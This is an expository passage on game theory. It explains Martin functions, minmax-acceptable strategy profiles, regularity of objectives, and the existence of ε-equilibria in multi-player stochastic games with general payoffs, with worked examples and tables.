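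The general version is called the *Martin function*, after the logician Donald Martin, who introduced it for two-player games in 1998. For each ε above zero, it assigns a number Dᵢ(h) to every history h and player i. These numbers define a one-shot game at each history, in which player i's payoff is the expected value of Dᵢ at the next history. Let gᵢ(h) be player i's minmax value in this one-shot game. The function has three properties:

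1. Dᵢ(h) is at most vᵢ(h) and at least vᵢ(h) − ε.
2. Dᵢ(h) is at most gᵢ(h).
3. If, from some history onwards, a strategy profile always gives player i at least gᵢ(h) in the one-shot game at h, then it also gives player i at least gᵢ(h) in the infinite game after each of those histories.

The third property means that a player who plays well in every one-shot game also plays well overall. Flesch and Solan note that, for long-run average payoffs, functions of this kind already appear in Mertens and Neyman's 1981 proof and in Neyman's 2003 extension to more players.

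To show that such functions exist, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues use an imaginary game between two new players, whom we can call Claimant and Sceptic. Scale player i's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Claimant wants to show that player i's minmax value is at least c, and starts by promising c. At each stage:

- Claimant assigns a new promise to every joint action. If these promises were the payoffs of a one-shot game, player i's minmax value in it would have to be at least the current promise.
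- Sceptic picks a joint action with a positive promise, which becomes the current promise.

Claimant wins if the resulting play gives player i a positive payoff that is at least the limit superior of the promises. Claimant and Sceptic take turns and see all earlier moves, so one of them has a winning strategy by an earlier theorem of Martin's. If c is below player i's minmax value, Claimant has the winning strategy.

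Claimant's winning strategy attaches a promise to each history. Whatever strategies the opponents use, player i can reply so that the expected promise hardly falls, and the final payoff is at least the level to which the promises keep returning. Along some histories, the promises can sink far below the minmax value. The construction restarts with a higher promise whenever this happens, in order to obtain the first property.

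### Giving everyone at least the minmax value

The Martin function gives a direct way to construct a strategy profile that treats every player well enough after every history. At each history h, let the players use a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game there. The Nash bound for one-shot games gives player i at least gᵢ(h), so the third property applies. Player i's expected payoff in the infinite game after h is therefore at least

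gᵢ(h) ≥ Dᵢ(h) ≥ vᵢ(h) − ε.

This holds for all players and all histories at once. Flesch and Solan call such a profile *minmax ε-acceptable*. Every subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium is also acceptable, but some games have none, so we cannot use these equilibria to prove that acceptable profiles exist.

An acceptable profile need not be an equilibrium. In the four-state game, suppose Player 1 always moves from a to c and Player 2 always moves from b to d. Both players get 1 when play starts at a and 2 when it starts at b, and these payoffs are at least their minmax values. But Player 1 could get 2 from a by moving to b.

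In 2016, Robert Simon asked whether a three-player stochastic game could have payoffs that add up to zero on every play and still give each player a strictly positive minmax value. Acceptable profiles answer this question. Each player could then defend a positive payoff against the other two, but all three could never get positive payoffs at once. With two players and finitely many actions this is impossible, because one player's value is minus the other's. With three players, an ε-equilibrium would rule it out, but nobody knows whether every such game has one.

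If all three values were at least 0.3, a minmax 0.1-acceptable profile would give each player at least 0.2 in expectation, so the expected total would be at least 0.6. But the total is zero on every play, so no such game exists. By the same argument, the players' minmax values cannot add up to more than the supremum of the total payoff over all plays.

With a mediator, the players can turn an acceptable profile into a correlated ε-equilibrium. At each stage, the mediator draws every player's action from the profile and privately tells each player which action to take. One stage later, the mediator reveals all the recommendations to everyone, so the players can see who disobeyed and hold that player to the minmax value from then on. Without the mediator, they could not tell whether a player had drawn an unlikely action honestly.

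A player gains almost nothing by disobeying. A player who disobeys gets, up to a small error, at most Dᵢ at the next history. Disobeying doesn't raise the expected value of Dᵢ, because the mixed actions form an equilibrium of the one-shot game. A player who obeys gets at least the expected value of Dᵢ under obedience. Ayala Mashiah-Yaakovi proved in 2015 that these correlated equilibria always exist, and the Martin function makes the proof much shorter.

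### Objectives that show failure or success in finite time

The block version of "win infinitely often" is a *closed* objective, meaning that in every losing play, the player's loss is certain after finitely many stages. An objective is *open* if in every winning play, the player's win is certain after finitely many stages. Safety objectives are closed and reachability objectives are open.

The *regularity theorem* of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues concerns any Borel objective W of player i. For every ε above zero, there is

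- a closed objective, at least as strict as W, whose minmax value is at least vᵢ(W) − ε, and
- an open objective, at least as lenient as W, whose minmax value is at most vᵢ(W) + ε.

Martin had proved this for two players with finitely many actions. The new theorem allows any finite number of players and countably many actions.

The closed objective comes from Claimant's winning strategy. The plays that can occur against this strategy form a closed set, and they all satisfy W because Claimant wins them. Similarly, Sceptic's winning strategy gives the open objective when c is slightly above the minmax value.

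The theorem also implies that, even if W is complicated, player i can come within ε of the minmax value by avoiding a fixed set of histories, those after which the closed objective can no longer be met.

Probabilities can be approximated by closed and open sets in the same way, but minmax values differ from probabilities in another respect. As a sequence of sets grows, their probabilities converge to the probability of their union, but their minmax values may not converge to the value of the union. Suppose that Player 2 makes all the choices, and let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be different plays. In the nth version of the game, Player 1 wins unless the play is pₙ or a later one on the list. Player 2 can always follow pₙ, so Player 1's value is 0 in every version. The winning sets grow with n, and their union is the set of all plays, which has value 1.

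### A play on which everyone wins

Suppose that each of n players either wins or loses, that they have finitely many actions, and that their minmax values add up to more than n − 1, as when three players each have a value of 0.7. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that there is then a play in which every player wins. Following that play is a Nash equilibrium that needs no threats, because no player can do better than win.

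The proof uses regularity to reduce the infinite game to finite ones:

1. Replace each player's objective with a stricter closed one. Regularity lets us keep the sum of the minmax values above n − 1.
2. Stop the game after m stages. Say that a player survives if some continuation would still meet that player's closed objective. The finite game has a Nash equilibrium, in which each player survives with probability at least the minmax value of the closed objective.
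3. The probabilities of not surviving add up to less than 1, so all players survive together with positive probability. For every m, there is therefore a history of m stages that all of them survive.
4. Since there are finitely many actions, some infinite play has only such histories as its beginnings. If it failed a closed objective, the failure would show after finitely many stages. It therefore meets all the objectives.

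A sum of exactly n − 1 does not guarantee a play that wins for every player. If two players each choose heads or tails once, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ, both have a value of 1/2. The values add up to 1, but no play wins for both.

The theorem can also fail if there are infinitely many actions. Suppose two players each name a whole number at every stage, and a player wins by naming the larger number at every stage from some point on. A player who knows the other's strategy can name numbers so large that, with probability 1, the other matches or exceeds them only finitely often. Both players therefore have a minmax value of 1, but they cannot both win, so the game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/2. If instead the loser pays the winner 1, the payoffs always add up to zero while both values are positive, so the answer to Simon's question also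 depends on having finitely many actions.

### When the value never changes

A player's minmax value is the same after every history if the payoff is prefix-independent and the available actions never change. It can also stay the same when early moves matter a lot. In an example from Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, two players choose heads or tails at every stage. Player 1 wins the first stage if the choices match. From then on, the winner of each stage wins the next one if the choices match, and the loser wins it if they differ. Each player wants to win infinitely many stages.

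If both always choose heads, Player 1 wins every stage. If Player 2 chooses tails at the first stage only, Player 2 wins every stage. But after any history, each player can defend a probability of 1/2 of winning the next stage, so both always have a minmax value of 1.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that a game with finitely many players and actions has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero if every player's value is constant in this way. In this equilibrium, the players follow a fixed sequence of actions and randomise only to punish.

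A play is good for player i if it gives player i a payoff of at least vᵢ − ε. The first step is to show that player i can always reply to the opponents so that the play is good with probability 1. For example, suppose the highest payoff is 1, the minmax value is 1/2 and ε is 0.1. Player i has a reply whose expected payoff is at least 0.45 after every history. A play that is not good gives player i less than 0.4, so the probability of a good play must be at least 1/12 after every history, since otherwise the expected payoff would be below 0.45.

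By Lévy's zero-one law, the conditional probability of an event given the history so far tends to 1 if the event occurs and to 0 if it does not. The conditional probability that the play is good never falls below 1/12, so it cannot tend to 0. The play is therefore good with probability 1.

If each player's objective is a good play, every minmax value is 1, and the values add up to n. By the theorem about sums, some play is good for everyone. The players follow it, and if player i deviates, the others hold player i's payoff to at most vᵢ + ε. They can do this after any history because the value never changes. No player can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

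### Which payoffs these equilibria can have

In the folk theorem for long-run averages, we first form all weighted averages of the stage payoffs and then discard those that give some player less than the minmax value. With general payoff functions and constant minmax values, we instead first discard the plays that give some player less than the minmax value and then form weighted averages of the payoffs of the remaining plays.

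If the game has finitely many possible payoff vectors, the limits of ε-equilibrium payoffs as ε goes to zero are the weighted averages of the individually rational payoff vectors. If it has infinitely many, we find these limits by taking all plays that give each player i at least vᵢ − ε, forming all limits and weighted averages of their payoff vectors, and then letting ε go to zero.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues illustrate this with two players. Player 1 chooses T, M or B at each stage, and Player 2 chooses L, C or R. The payoffs depend on how often certain combinations occur in the long run:

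| Long-run behaviour | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (T, L) or (M, C) at more than half of the stages | 1 | 1 |
| (B, L) with frequency 1 | 4 | −1 |
| (T, R) with frequency 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

Both minmax values are 0. If Player 1 always plays B, Player 2 can get at most 0, and if Player 2 always plays R, Player 1 can get at most 0. Each of these strategies also guarantees at least 0 to the player who uses it.

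Only the payoff vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) give both players at least 0, so the equilibrium payoffs form the line segment between them. The players can reach the midpoint by holding a lottery at the first stage. Player 1 picks T or M and Player 2 picks L or C, each with equal probability. If the result is (T, L) or (M, C), they play (T, L) forever, and otherwise they play (B, R) forever. As long as one player randomises evenly, the other cannot change the odds.

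The payoff (3, 0) gives both players at least 0. It is a weighted average of the possible payoffs, but the only way to obtain it is to use (4, −1) with probability 4/5 and (−1, 4) with probability 1/5. On the plays that pay (4, −1), Player 2 is eventually almost certain to end up with −1. Player 2 can then switch to R forever and get at least 0. This raises Player 2's expected payoff by about 0.8, so (3, 0) is not an equilibrium payoff.

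The result changes if the players receive payoffs at every stage and care about the long-run average. Let (T, L) and (M, C) give (1, 1) each time they occur, (B, L) give (4, −1), (T, R) give (−1, 4), and every other combination give (0, 0). Both minmax values are again 0. The players can repeat a cycle of four stages of (B, L) and one of (T, R), which gives them averages of 3 and 0. Player 2 accepts the four stages at −1 because a stage at 4 follows. The equilibrium payoffs now fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). In the original game, the same cycle gives both players 0, because neither combination has frequency 1.

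The general proof follows the argument about (3, 0). For small enough ε, the plays in an ε-equilibrium that leave some player more than ε^(1/3) below the minmax value have a total probability of at most nε^(1/3). With two players and an ε of one in a million, plays that leave some player more than 0.01 below the minmax value have a total probability of at most 0.02.

A payoff that depends on the whole play can also give the players more than averaging would suggest. Consider a game in which at most one of two players can win each stage, and each player's payoff is the limit superior of the share of stages that player has won. If they take turns winning in blocks of rapidly growing length, like those that gave both players a limit inferior of 0 in an earlier example, both get a payoff of 1. With fixed shares, their payoffs would add up to at most 1.

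### Does an ε-equilibrium always exist?

If minmax values change with the history, a punishment may fail to deter a deviation. A player can steer the play towards a history where their minmax value is higher, and then do better than before even under the most severe punishment. The players may also have to randomise along the agreed path, and each may prefer some of the random outcomes to others.

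In every game, these problems become manageable after at least one history, and Flesch and Solan use this to prove the existence result mentioned earlier. Under the acceptable profile constructed above, the expected value of Dᵢ never falls from one stage to the next. Since Dᵢ is bounded, it converges with probability 1. After some history, all the players' minmax values and expected payoffs are therefore very likely to stay almost constant. The players can then use statistical tests to detect deviations and punish them effectively. The theorem does not give an equilibrium from the start of the game, because the players may never reach that history.

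If players take turns and there are no chance moves, an ε-equilibrium always exists. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman observed this for finitely many players, and Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, extend it to countably many. Their survey of turn-based games with finitely many players and finitely many choices at each stage shows how much depends on the payoff function:

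| Payoffs | ε-equilibrium | Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Upper semicontinuous | Always | Always | Always | Not always |
| Lower semicontinuous | Always | Not always | Always | Not always |
| Borel | Always | Not always | Not always | Not always |

A payoff is continuous if a long enough history determines it almost exactly, as with discounting. It is upper semicontinuous if the objective "get at least r" is closed for every r, and lower semicontinuous if "get more than r" is open for every r. For example, if a player gets 1 − 1/n for stopping at stage n and 0 for never stopping, the payoff is lower semicontinuous. The player has no best strategy, because stopping one stage later always gives a little more.

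When players move simultaneously, ε-equilibria are known to exist only for some classes of games. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves existence for two-player stochastic games with shift-invariant payoffs. Repeated games with tail-measurable payoffs also have ε-equilibria, even with countably many players. The general question is whether every stochastic game with finitely many players and actions, at most countably many states, and bounded Borel payoffs has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Flesch and Solan described this as a long-standing open problem in 2022.

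Many stopping games are special cases of this question, including the four-player games that Simon and colleagues left open in November 2026. The infinite horizon makes the question difficult, because with a known last stage one could work backwards from it. Simon and colleagues' result for three players depends on discrete time. They cite a 2005 example of a three-player stopping game in continuous time that has no approximate equilibrium, even though its payoffs are constant.
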